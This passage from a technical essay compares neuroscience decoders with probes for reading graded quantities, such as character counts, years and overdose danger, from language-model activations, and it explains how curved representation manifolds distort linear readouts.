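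Bracket depth and table column needed only one component in all three models. Indentation needed two or three in the Gemma models and table row three or four, but both needed only one in the middle layers of Qwen. Order of magnitude needed four or five everywhere, and its averages showed no clear order. Bassi and Tomar conclude that clean one-dimensional codes appear when the value can be computed locally, from the token itself, and that values that depend on several positions or on meaning have more complicated shapes.

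This conclusion rests on few cases, and bracket depth is a weak one. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, so the single component mostly separates depth 0 from the rest. Probes fitted the training brackets almost perfectly but got only 53 to 57 percent of held-out ones right. Bracket depth is also not obviously local, since it depends on how many earlier brackets are still open. Counting components measures the embedding dimension, so it would make Haiku's character code look complicated even though a single number locates any point on it.

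Bassi and Tomar also replaced an activation's components along the three leading directions with those from a token that had a different value. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, this cut the probe's accuracy from 93 to 43 percent, while replacing the components along three random directions made almost no difference. The information the probe uses is therefore concentrated in the three leading directions, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the model's output depends on that information.

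A linear probe recovered order of magnitude with an R squared of 0.54 to 0.69 at the best layer, even though the averages formed no orderly curve. This result matters for reading a dose such as 8,000 milligrams. The choice of probe may partly explain the modest R squared. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care* reports that different model families encode numbers as nearly identical sets of waves, and that researchers who ignore this wave structure misjudge how accurately models encode numbers.

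### A catalogue of shapes in Llama-3.1-8B

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected shapes for a wider range of quantities from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For most quantities, they filled a sentence template, such as "They are … years old", with different values and took the activation at the last token. Temperature, age, text formality and sentence length trace roughly straight lines. Days of the week form a circle, and years form a helix. Colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. Moving activations along several of these shapes changed the model's next-word probabilities smoothly.

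A single template keeps the wording constant, so the catalogue doesn't show whether a shape stays the same when the prompt is reworded. For temperature, age and year, it also doesn't show how much of the shape comes from the numeral rather than the quantity it expresses. Many features on the helix of years respond to the final digit and recur every ten years, which suggests that part of the helix's winding comes from how the model encodes digits.

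Bhalla and colleagues then asked whether sparse autoencoders recover these shapes. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a small fixed group of features, no more than the shape's embedding dimension, spans the whole shape. In tiling, each feature covers one stretch of it. They trained autoencoders of five designs and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Many partly redundant features respond to overlapping stretches, and adding features keeps improving the reconstruction well beyond the embedding dimension. Haiku's ten features for a six-dimensional curve are a clearer example of tiling.

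A single feature is therefore a poor probe for a graded quantity, because it covers only part of the range and may also respond to other things. Groups of features are more informative. Autoencoders of different designs learned different features, but the groups covering a given shape gave closely matching positions along it.

Bhalla and colleagues found such groups of features without labels by looking for features that tend to fire together or exclude one another. Comparing the features' directions did not identify the groups well, because neighbouring stretches of a curve can point in quite different directions. The search recovered the shapes for temperature and colour, as well as one they had not looked for, which tracks how imprecise a scientific measurement is.

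### Why the curves bend

One explanation for the curves is that models gain from bending them through extra dimensions because each layer starts with linear operations, as *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests. If a model represents a quantity *z*, such as temperature, along a straight line, any linear readout of it has the form *az* + *b*, which can only rise, fall or stay constant as *z* increases. Such a readout can track how hot it is but not how pleasant it is, which peaks in the middle of the range. If the line also bends along a second axis in proportion to *z*², a linear readout can peak in the middle.

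They also explain what distance along such a curve means. Scale each activation to length 1, and suppose that for nearby values at distance *d*, the cosine similarity of the activations *u* and *v* falls as 1 − *cd*². Then

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\,u\cdot v \approx 2c\,d^2, \qquad \text{so} \quad \|u - v\| \approx \sqrt{2c}\;d$$

The length of the curve between two points, measured by adding up small steps along it, is proportional to the difference between the values they represent. The straight-line distance between far-apart points is not a reliable measure of that difference, because the curve may bend back towards itself.

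Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than early ones. Distances along the curve matched a logarithmic scale of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.99. A readout based on equal spacing would therefore put the years in the right order but give the wrong intervals between them.

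The similarities themselves may come from the training text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, whichever months they are. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved what follows for static word vectors. The principal components must be waves, for the same mathematical reason as in a population of identically tuned head-direction cells. For values on a loop, wave *n* goes round *n* times, and its variance is proportional to

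$$\frac{1}{1 + \pi^2 n^2 \sigma^2}$$

where σ is now the distance over which the association between two words fades. The slowest waves carry the most variance, so the first two components show a circle and later ones add ripples. For years, which don't loop back, the same argument gives an open, rippled curve. The predicted shapes match the activations of large language models as well as static word vectors.

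When Karkada and colleagues deleted all counts of months appearing together from their Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also indicate the season. A curve can come straight from word statistics, which is consistent with Barenholtz's finding that static word vectors hold much of the information about places.

Word statistics can't explain the curve for Haiku's character count in the same way, because a word like "called" can appear at any position in a line. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a way to fit many counts into few dimensions. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions. Placing them all on one straight line would require either tiny gaps between neighbours or very large activations, which the model's normalisation steps would shrink. A curve through a few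 dimensions keeps the activations similar in size and neighbouring counts distinguishable.

They checked this in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve like the one in Haiku. In both curves, the similarity between points drops below zero with distance and then partly recovers, because many values have to fit into few dimensions.

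### The case for straight lines

Many researchers assume that a model encodes a quantity as a direction, with the value increasing along it. Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) was an early success for this linear view. Their linear probes recovered the coordinates of places and the dates of historical events from a model's activations, even from only a few principal components. Barenholtz's results cast doubt on whether such probes are evidence of a world model, but linear probes can still read the values.

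Causal evidence also comes from *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, in which El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues found linear subspaces that encode attributes such as year of birth. Changing the activations within these subspaces changed the models' answers to questions such as which of two footballers was born first. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that a pretrained model arranges size adjectives, digits and months by rank, each group in its own low-dimensional subspace. In the Llama catalogue, most quantities that run from low to high have roughly straight representations.

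Even for Haiku's character count, a linear readout loses little accuracy. If counts from 1 to 150 are equally common, its R squared of 0.985 corresponds to a typical error of 5.3 characters. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each count, a method that doesn't assume the counts lie along a line, and the typical error was 5 characters.

Karkada and colleagues explain why linear probes work so well on curves. A probe can take a weighted sum of the waves that make up the curve, as a Fourier series builds a straight ramp from sines. For evenly spaced values on a loop, their result implies an R squared of 0.61 from one wave, which traces a flat circle, 0.83 from three waves and 0.89 from five. So a linear probe that fails on a flat ring can do well on a rippled one, and its success doesn't show that the model represents the quantity along a straight line.

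The linear and curved views predict different results for other measurements. If a quantity lies on a line, the activation halfway between those for two values represents the value halfway between them. If it lies on a curve, that midpoint is off the curve, and for opposite points on a circle it is the centre, which represents no value. Deleting the probe's direction should erase a quantity that lies on a line but leave one on a curve partly readable. Features that follow the quantity should rise or fall steadily if a single direction encodes it, whereas a curved code should produce features that peak in the middle of the range. Haiku's character count has features that peak this way and occupies six dimensions, so it fits the curved view.

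Another way to test whether a model represents a quantity along a line or a curve is to train a probe on part of the range and apply it to the rest. Suppose a probe is fitted to doses from 500 to 4,000 milligrams. If the representation is a line, the probe's reading should keep rising for doses up to 20,000 milligrams. If it is a curve, it bends away from the probe's direction, so the reading levels off or falls as the dose becomes more dangerous.

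## How neuroscientists decode a curved code

A single linear readout can't recover the angle from a flat ring, but two of them can. Suppose a heading of θ puts the activity at the point (cos θ, sin θ). Any linear readout of that point has the form

$$w\cdot x + b = A\cos(\theta-\theta_0) + b$$

The readout rises over one half of the circle and falls over the other, so nearly every value occurs at two headings. If all headings are equally common and we write them as numbers from 0 to 360, the best-fitting readout is 180 − 114.6 sin θ, where θ is the heading. It gives 65 for a heading of 90 degrees, and 180 for headings of both 0 and 180 degrees.

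Now fit one linear readout to the cosine of the heading and another to the sine. At 300 degrees they return 0.5 and −0.87. The first value fits headings of 60 and 300 degrees and the second fits 240 and 300, so only 300 fits both. The two-argument arctangent, which uses the signs of both readouts to find the right quarter of the circle, performs this last step:

$$\hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(\hat s,\hat c)$$

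The fitted part of the decoder is still linear, since the arctangent has no weights to fit. In *A Comparison of Neural Decoding Methods and Population Coding*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) used this conversion to compare twelve decoders of head direction.

### Decoders based on preferred directions and tuning curves

The population vector is the oldest idea of this kind. Each cell votes for its preferred direction $\phi_k$ with a strength equal to its firing rate $r_k$:

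$$\hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\Bigl(\sum_k r_k\sin\phi_k,\ \sum_k r_k\cos\phi_k\Bigr)$$

The three cells from the earlier example prefer 0, 120 and 240 degrees. If each fires 10 spikes on average at its preferred heading, the averages are 8.8, 3.2 and 0.4 spikes when the head is at 30 degrees. In one short window, the cells might fire 9, 3 and 0 spikes. The cosine sum is then 7.5 and the sine sum is 2.6, so the estimate is 19 degrees, 11 degrees too low. Most of this error comes from having so few cells. With a dozen evenly spaced cells of the same shape and no noise, the population vector is almost exact.

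*Biases in neural population codes with a few active neurons* shows that the population vector gives the maximum-likelihood estimate when there are many cells, the tuning curves have a particular bell shape and the noise is Poisson, meaning that the variance of a spike count equals its mean. Otherwise its estimates usually vary more from trial to trial than those of other decoders. The method also needs cells whose preferred directions cover the whole circle. Firing rates can't be negative, so cells that all prefer directions in one half of the circle can never produce an estimate in the other half. The method also fails in mouse visual cortex. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* reports that most cells there respond to two opposite directions of motion, so their contributions largely cancel.

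The optimal linear estimator keeps the weighted sum but replaces each preferred direction with a vector $D_c$ that minimises the average squared error:

$$D_c = \sum_i (Q^{-1})_{ci}\,L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the centre of mass of cell *i*'s tuning curve, and $Q$ records how strongly the firing rates of each pair of cells are correlated. Inverting $Q$ gives less weight to cells that duplicate one another, so a cluster of cells with the same preference no longer dominates the estimate. The new vectors must still cover the whole circle. The Wiener filter, which is multiple linear regression on the firing rates in one or more time bins, avoids this restriction if it includes a constant, because a below-average rate is then evidence against a direction.

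Maximum likelihood decoding uses the whole tuning curve. For each candidate heading, it asks how probable the observed spikes would be, and it picks the heading that makes them most probable. *Natural switches in behaviour rapidly modulate hippocampal coding* decodes bats' positions this way. If spike counts are Poisson and the neurons fire independently once the heading is fixed, the log-likelihood is

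$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_i n_i \log f_i(\theta) - \sum_i f_i(\theta) + \text{constant}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of spikes from cell *i* and $f_i(\theta)$ is the number its tuning curve predicts. For the counts 9, 3 and 0, leaving out the constant, this gives 8.9 at 0 degrees, 10.6 at 30 and 9.4 at 60. It peaks at 33 degrees, much closer to the true heading than the population vector's 19.

For some tuning curves, maximum likelihood reduces to the two linear readouts of the ring example. *Synaptic weights that correlate with presynaptic selectivity increase decoding performance* derives this for cells tuned to the orientation of a bar, where the estimate is half the arctangent of the ratio of two weighted sums. The arctangent is halved because a bar looks the same after a 180-degree turn.

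A Bayesian decoder also uses a prior, which gives the probability of each heading before the spikes arrived. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, the most probable heading in the example moves from 33 to 25 degrees. The decoder can report this peak, the mean of the resulting distribution, or the whole distribution, which also shows how uncertain the estimate is. *Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation* explains that the peak approaches the maximum likelihood estimate as the population of neurons grows.

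Likelihood decoders depend on accurate tuning curves and an accurate noise model. A noise model that treats neurons as independent is wrong when their noise is correlated. The number of candidates also grows quickly with the number of quantities being decoded. Heading in steps of 6 degrees needs only 60 candidates, but three quantities at that resolution need 216,000. When the prior is informative, an estimate may be accurate because of the prior rather than the neurons' activity.

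### Adding time

Heads and hands move smoothly, so the previous estimate says a lot about the next one. The Kalman filter uses this. It has one equation for how the state $x$ changes and one for how the spike counts $y$ depend on it:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = H x_t + q_t$$

In studies of movement, the state usually contains the hand's position, velocity and acceleration. The matrices $A$ and $H$ come from training data, and $w$ and $q$ are Gaussian noise. At each step the filter predicts the new state and then corrects the prediction using the latest spikes. If the predicted speed is 40 cm/s with a variance of 4, and the estimate from the spikes alone is 50 cm/s with a variance of 12, the filter moves 4/(4 + 12) = 1/4 of the way from the prediction to the spike estimate and returns 42.5 cm/s.

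The spike equation is linear, so it doesn't fit a neuron whose firing peaks in the middle of the range. For heading, Xu and colleagues used the cosine and sine as the state, which gives every cell a peak, but always a broad, cosine-shaped one. They also tested a generalized linear model, which keeps the equation for the state but treats spike counts as Poisson, with the logarithm of the firing rate linear in the state. Its fitted tuning curves looked more like the measured ones.

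Neural networks require much weaker assumptions about the form of the code. A feedforward network takes the firing rates from all recent time bins at once and passes them through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear steps. A recurrent network goes through the bins in order and carries a hidden state from one to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with gates that control what the hidden state keeps. These decoders can fit a curved code without anyone specifying its shape, but they can also fit the noise in the training data, and their weights are hard to interpret.

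### Two comparisons with different results

In *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (2020), Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues compared ten decoders, and an ensemble that combined eight of them, on three neural recordings. Monkeys moved a cursor with a handle in the first two, and rats chased rewards on a platform in the third. In each of ten rounds, the researchers trained the decoders on 80 percent of the data, chose settings using another 10 percent, and ran the final test on the remaining 10 percent.

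| Recording | Neurons | Length | Decoded quantity | Wiener filter R² | LSTM R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | 164 | 21 min | Cursor velocity | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Somatosensory cortex | 52 | 51 min | Cursor velocity | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Hippocampus | 46 | 75 min | Rat's position | 0.35 | 0.62 |

In each recording, the LSTM explained more than 40 percent of the variance that the Wiener filter missed. The simpler feedforward network did almost as well, and the ensemble explained slightly more. A naive Bayes decoder, which combines tuning curves under the independence assumption, did nearly as well as the networks on the hippocampal data but reached only 0.26 and 0.36 for cursor velocity.

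Both networks still beat the Wiener and Kalman filters with only two minutes of training data from motor or somatosensory cortex, although flexible decoders are thought to need a lot of data. With one minute, the Kalman filter sometimes did as well as the networks. Glaser and colleagues suggest that the networks worked with so little data because they were small, with around 100,000 parameters, and because the tasks were simple. They expect linear methods to do relatively better on noisier signals, such as those from brain scanners.

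Xu and colleagues found hardly any benefit from using more flexible decoders. Their 27 datasets, each with only a handful of head-direction cells, came from five regions of the rat brain. They trained each decoder on three quarters of a recording and used it to predict head direction in the rest. The LSTM had the smallest median error, averaging 34 degrees across datasets, where random guessing would give 90. The population vector and the optimal linear estimator did clearly worse than the others. The differences among the remaining ten decoders, which included the Wiener and Kalman filters and six machine-learning methods, were not statistically significant.

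Several things could explain why the two studies disagree. Converting heading to a cosine and a sine already handles the ring's main nonlinearity, which leaves less for a network to learn. Three to nine cells also carry limited information, and for 11 of the 12 decoders the error fell as the number of cells rose. Accuracy also depended on the brain region and was highest in the anterior thalamus. The statistical test pooled all the datasets, so large differences between recordings may have hidden modest differences between decoders.

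### Reading position along the manifold

Every decoder so far needs training examples with known headings or movements. Spline parameterization for unsupervised decoding (SPUD) does without them. Researchers developed it on the mouse head-direction recordings of Peyrache and colleagues, and it works in five steps:

1. Smooth the spikes into firing rates. An optional step, Isomap, lays the points out in fewer dimensions while preserving distances along the manifold.
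2. Use persistent homology to find the shape, in this case a ring.
3. Place a few anchor points in the cloud of activity, join them into a closed loop, and adjust them until the loop runs close to the data. A penalty on length discourages needless twists.
4. Number the positions along the loop by distance, from 0 to 360 degrees.
5. For new activity, find the nearest point on the loop and read off its number.

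Researchers can also compute each cell's tuning curve from the resulting angles, once they have chosen a starting point and direction. These curves captured about 71 percent of the variance of tuning curves based on the measured heading. Good decoding, with a root-mean-square error below about 29 degrees, was possible in three of the seven mice.

*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports a stricter test of another label-free method. The researchers built a decoder from neural activity during REM sleep and applied it to activity recorded while the animal was awake, adjusting only the rotation and reflection to get the best fit.

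A label-free decoder can also reveal activity that a decoder trained on behaviour distorts. In non-REM sleep, when the ring widens into a cone, SPUD showed slow, random drift alternating with smooth sweeps about eight times faster than waking movements. Decoders trained on waking data force this activity onto the waking ring, which makes the sweeps look mostly like random drift.

SPUD depends on finding the right shape first, and outliers can cause persistent homology to identify the wrong one. Assigning values by distance along the curve also assumes that equal distances correspond to equal changes in the quantity. This was true for mouse headings but not for the years in GPT-2.

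CEBRA learns the layout with a neural network instead of fitting a curve. Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, train the network on comparisons between moments in a recording. Each comparison has a reference moment $x$, a positive example $y_+$ that should end up near it, and a set of negative examples $y_i$ that should end up further away. Training minimises the average of

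$$-\psi(x,y_+) + \log\sum_i e^{\psi(x,y_i)}$$

where ψ measures how similar the network's outputs are for two moments. In the label-guided version, the positive example comes from a moment with a similar label, such as a nearby position. In the time-only version it comes from a nearby time, and no behavioural labels are necessary.

The network outputs a point in a space with a few dimensions. Turning that point into an estimate requires a separate decoder, which *BRAID* (2025) notes CEBRA does not include. Schneider and colleagues add a nearest-neighbour decoder, which finds the training points closest to a new one and uses their labels.

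They tested this on a rat running along a 1.6-metre track. The median error was about 5 cm, compared with 12 cm for an earlier method. Label-guided training could impose a neat layout on activity that has none, so they also trained CEBRA with shuffled labels. The median error rose from 5.8 to 44.7 cm and R squared fell from 0.73 to −0.50. The time-only version also produced a ring, as expected if the rat's outward and return runs activate different cells. In their 2022 preprint of the same title, Schneider, Lee and Mathis report an R squared of 0.88 for a monkey's hand position, compared with 0.74 for linear regression on all the neurons.

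### Matching activity to stored trajectories

Perkins and colleagues built a decoder called MINT on their findings about the hand-pedal task. It stores a library of the paths that neural activity took during training, rather than describing the manifold with a formula. For each moment on a path, the library holds every neuron's firing rate and the corresponding position, velocity or muscle activity.

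To decode, MINT computes the Poisson log-likelihood of the last few hundred milliseconds of spikes for each stored moment. It picks the best match on any path and the best on a different path, then looks for the most likely point on the straight line between them. Its output mixes the two stored movements in the same proportions. For four reaches with 1,000 moments each, MINT computes at most 4,000 likelihoods, each a sum of numbers from a precomputed table. It can therefore use a realistic noise model without searching the whole activity space.

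Perkins and colleagues compared MINT with the Kalman filter, the Wiener filter, a feedforward network and a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. The four datasets covered turning a pedal, reaching through mazes, reaching to random targets, and reaches in which a robotic handle sometimes bumped the monkey's arm. Together they contained 15 groups of variables to decode, such as hand velocity or muscle length. MINT did better than both filters on all 15 groups and had the best result of any method on 11. On three of the other four, its R squared was less than 0.004 below that of the best method.

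MINT did worst relative to the networks on the reaches to random targets. That recording had no repeated movements to average, so another algorithm had to estimate the stored paths. In the maze task, a naive Bayes decoder, which also uses likelihoods, reached an R squared of only 0.69 for hand position and 0.09 for hand velocity, so likelihoods alone don't explain MINT's success on the other datasets.

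Perkins and colleagues also tested whether the decoders still worked on new movements. No method trained on forward pedalling could decode backward pedalling, although the same velocities occur in both. In another task, a monkey pushed on a fixed handle. MINT and the Wiener filter, trained on forces that rose or fell steadily, could decode an oscillation of 0.25 cycles per second but not one of 3 cycles per second, even though training had covered the full range of forces. A decoder trained on every value of a quantity can therefore still fail if the neural activity moves to a new region. With MINT, such cases can be detected, because even its best match makes many of the observed spikes very improbable.

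### Decoding for performance and decoding to understand

For someone controlling a robotic arm, the most accurate decoder is usually the best choice, whatever it does internally. Flexible decoders also help scientists estimate how much information a population of neurons carries, because a decoder that is too simple gives an underestimate. The LSTM got 0.62 from the 46 hippocampal cells, so a researcher who used only the Wiener filter, which got 0.35, might underestimate how much information those cells carry about the rat's location.

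The brain doesn't necessarily use everything a flexible decoder can recover. Glaser and colleagues point out that a powerful decoder might classify images from recordings of the retina, which contains information about everything in view, but this wouldn't mean the retina's purpose is to classify images. The decoder may perform computations that the brain performs several stages later or not at all. Schneider and colleagues likewise acknowledge a gap in understanding how CEBRA's layouts relate to computation by neurons.

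The argument for linear readouts is that a downstream neuron can compute something close to a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can recover in one step whatever a linear decoder can, provided it receives input from the right cells. The argument has limits, because circuits can do more than add. *Unraveling Functional Diversity of Cortical Synaptic Architecture* cites earlier work showing that weighted sums followed by divisive normalization, in which neurons' responses are divided by their combined activity, are enough for probabilistic decoding if the noise is Poisson-like. Simple sums can also come closer to an ideal decoder than they appear to. In a model of the barn owl's sound localization with 25,000 neurons, *Single trial Bayesian inference by population vector readout* finds that the population vector closely matches the Bayesian estimate on single trials. The neurons' preferred directions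 are distributed according to the prior, so their uneven coverage, normally a source of bias, supplies the prior.

A simulation by Perkins and colleagues shows that a decoder can be accurate without matching how a network produces its output. In their artificial network, the output, a muscle's activity, is a weighted sum of 1,200 spiking neurons. With access to all the neurons, a linear decoder had an R squared of 0.982, slightly better than MINT's 0.968. With only 5 percent of them, the linear decoder fell to 0.773 and MINT stayed at 0.967. The linear decoder has the right form, but it needs the neurons that carry the output, and the output accounts for only about 2 percent of the variance in the network's activity. MINT also uses the other 98 percent, which is related to the output but doesn't produce it.

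So a linear decoder may do poorly only because the experimenter recorded too few neurons, and a flexible decoder may do well by using activity that doesn't affect the output. Glaser and colleagues recommend running both kinds. A researcher who thinks a code has a particular form should build a decoder with that form and compare it with the best flexible decoder available. If it does much worse, the hypothesis probably misses something important about the code. If it does equally well, the proposed form is enough to extract the information, but only an experiment that changes the activity can show whether the brain reads it that way.

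## Choosing a probe for a graded quantity in a language model

To read the danger in the Tylenol message, a researcher has to decide how to turn an activation into a number, which labels to train on and how to combine readings from many tokens. Neuroscience has a similar decoder for almost every option, but activations differ from neural recordings. They have no trial-to-trial noise, but each one contains thousands of numbers, and a researcher may have only a few thousand labelled messages.

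### Linear probes

The simplest probe is the difference of means. The researcher averages the activations for dangerous messages, subtracts the average for safe ones and uses the result as the probe's weights. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) builds a set of such probes for the distance to the end of a sentence. Each probe is the average output of certain attention heads at one distance, minus their average at all other positions.

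Like the population vector, this method sets each weight without regard to the others. Suppose that the first number in an activation is danger plus message length, and the second is length alone. If long and short messages are equally dangerous on average, the difference of means gives the second number no weight, so length contaminates every reading. Regression gives it a weight of −1, which cancels the length exactly. Ridge regression, the counterpart of the Wiener filter and the optimal linear estimator, computes

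$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $X$ has one row per training activation, $y$ holds the labels, both have their averages subtracted, and λ is the penalty on large weights. The inverse accounts for correlations between the numbers in the activation. If λ is very large, these correlations hardly matter, and with yes-or-no labels the weights point along the difference of means.

Estimating thousands of correlated weights takes a lot of data. Bassi and Tomar's ridge probes for order of magnitude reached an R squared of more than 0.93 on their 4,000 training tokens, but only a modest R squared on held-out data. In Gemma-2-9B, the held-out R squared fell below zero at deeper layers.

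### What R squared hides at the ends of a curve

More data cannot make a linear probe follow a bend. Let a danger score $v$ run evenly from 0 to 100 along a half circle, at an angle φ = π(v − 50)/100 from the middle of the arc. The activation has two coordinates: sin φ, parallel to the line joining the two ends, and cos φ, perpendicular to it. By symmetry, the best linear readout of φ uses only sin φ. Its slope and R squared are

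$$\frac{E[\varphi\sin\varphi]}{E[\sin^2\varphi]} = \frac{2/\pi}{1/2} = \frac{4}{\pi}, \qquad R^2 = \frac{(2/\pi)^2}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{\pi^2}{12}} = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986$$

On the original scale, the estimate is 50 + 40.5 sin φ:

| True score | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 60 | 62.5 | +2.5 |
| 70 | 73.8 | +3.8 |
| 80 | 82.8 | +2.8 |
| 90 | 88.5 | −1.5 |
| 95 | 90.0 | −5.0 |
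| 100 | 90.5 | −9.5 |

The lower half of the scale mirrors the upper half, so a true score of 0 reads 9.5. The typical error is only 3.5 points, but the most dangerous message reads 90.5 instead of 100, so an alarm set at 91 would never go off. That reading is 40.5 points above the midpoint instead of 50, a shortfall of 19 percent.

R squared hides this because it averages over the whole range, and errors on severe cases affect it even less if those cases are rare. The researcher should therefore group held-out messages by their true score and look at the average error in each group. Random noise makes a regression shrink its estimates towards the average, so the errors grow in proportion to the distance from it. A bend instead produces the pattern in the table, with estimates too high over one part of the range and too low over the next.

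A fitted correction curve would remove the bias, because the reading still rises with danger, but it would not restore the lost resolution. Between true scores of 95 and 100, the reading changes by only half a point, so a little noise hides the difference. The perpendicular coordinate changes about 13 times as much over the same range, and a second linear readout could measure it.

### Labels set the scale

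In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on yes-or-no labels for cyber misuse and compared the output with a threshold, which is enough for deciding whether to block a request. Such a probe's score has no upper limit before the logistic step, but it does not necessarily measure severity. For example, a clearly described mild overdose may score higher than a vaguely described severe one. If the probe separates the training classes perfectly, multiplying all its weights by ten lowers the loss further, so the size of the scores depends on the weight penalty and on when training stopped.

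Numerical labels give a scale, but raw and logarithmic labels give different ones. With raw labels, squared error penalizes a prediction of 3,000 milligrams for a true dose of 1,000 as much as a prediction of 20,000 for a true dose of 18,000. With logarithmic labels, it penalizes the first error more than 100 times as much as the second.

Suppose the activation moves the same distance along a straight line each time the dose doubles from 500 to 16,000 milligrams. A linear probe trained on the logarithm of the dose fits perfectly. One trained on raw doses has an R squared of 0.82, and it predicts −1,900 milligrams for a dose of 500 and 12,400 for a dose of 16,000. The better choice depends on how the model spaces the values. GPT-2's spacing of years was close to logarithmic.

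### Reading a position on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues describe four ways to summarise Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count. One is to project the activation onto the six-dimensional subspace that contains the curve. This shows whether two activations have similar counts, but it doesn't return a number. The other three do:

- **Features.** The estimate comes from the relative strength of the active count features.
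- **Nearest point.** The estimate is the point on the curve closest to the projected activation, and the length of the projection indicates how confident the estimate is. SPUD reads mouse headings in a similar way.
- **Softmax over values.** A linear probe for each count from 1 to 150 gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This is the counterpart of maximum likelihood and Bayesian decoding, which also score every candidate value.

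The nearest point on the curve can jump to a distant value if the curve passes close to itself. A softmax probe has a related problem, but the researcher can see it in the output. If the probability is split evenly between counts of 20 and 80, the mean count is 50, which has almost no probability. This could happen in Haiku, where each probe's response falls as the count moves away from the probe's value and then partly recovers. A softmax probe trained on uneven data also learns how common each value was, which acts as a prior.

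### The Shape of Beliefs

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, used a softmax probe to read a quantity that the prompt never states. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so after each comma it produces a complete probability distribution for the next number. After about 100 numbers, this distribution closely matched the one that generated the list.

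The activations at the commas traced one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700, and another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200. Adding the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new standard deviation did not predict the activation when both changed, so a probe for the mean that works at one standard deviation may be inaccurate at another.

The researchers also changed the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. An observer who assumed a fixed distribution would estimate the mean at only 336 after 100 of the new numbers. The model's predicted mean moved to 700 much faster. Its predicted spread widened first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

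Sarfati and colleagues divided the means into nine classes from 300 to 700 for the probe. Its accuracy on held-out activations rose from 87 percent in the first layer to 99 percent in the last. The training included no information that 300 is closer to 350 than to 700, but the weights still changed smoothly from one class to the next, and the weights for 350 could be estimated from those for 300 and 400. They call a set of probes that tile the curve in this way a linear field probe.

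A probe trained only to tell 300 from 350 transferred poorly to other pairs, as expected when a code is curved. In the first layer, where the researchers show this test, its accuracy fell as they applied it to pairs further along the curve, such as 400 and 450.

Straight-line steering caused a different problem by widening the predicted spread. To move the predicted mean from 300 to 500, the researchers added half the difference between the average last-layer activations for 300 and 700. The mean reached 500, but the spread grew well beyond 100. Moving the activation along a curve fitted through the averages kept the spread much closer to 100. Interpolating the probe weights held it steady only for means between about 300 and 500. Other Llama, LFM and OLMo models showed similar curves, but the study covers only lists of numbers.

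Activations can lie on a curve even when the model uses only part of its structure. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B which of two two-digit numbers was larger. The activations for the numbers lay on a curve, but copying only their position along a single direction from another prompt often changed the answer. The model encodes the two numbers along nearly perpendicular directions, adds the results and compares the numbers in the plane those directions span. A linear probe along these directions would read what the model uses for this task. Recovering the number itself would still require a correction curve, because the position along each direction is a nonlinear function of the number.

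### Tangent directions and the meaning of a probe's weights

The tangent direction is the direction in which the activation moves when the quantity changes slightly. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) uses it to separate straight codes from curved ones. If a quantity is encoded as the strength of a fixed direction, increasing it moves the activation along that direction. If it is encoded as a position on a circle around the origin, changing it slightly moves the activation at right angles to the activation vector. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space, which contains all its tangent directions, should therefore keep the straight parts and remove most of the curved ones.

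Separating the tangent and perpendicular parts worked in a small network that used circles to add numbers modulo 53 and also reconstructed a list of eight numbers. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the reconstruction but reduced the addition to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part did the opposite.

The results for language models were mixed. Mackey and colleagues used the J-lens, which translates an activation into the words it tends to make more likely later. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the tangent part gave readings as good as or better than the full activation on all six sets of tests. On intermediate results in arithmetic, the perpendicular part gave better readings than the full activation in OLMo-2-7B, while in Llama-3.2-3B each part alone did worse than the full activation. The J-lens depends partly on directions in which real activations never move, and the researchers could change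 its readout while barely changing the model's output. They point out that linear probes don't share this weakness.

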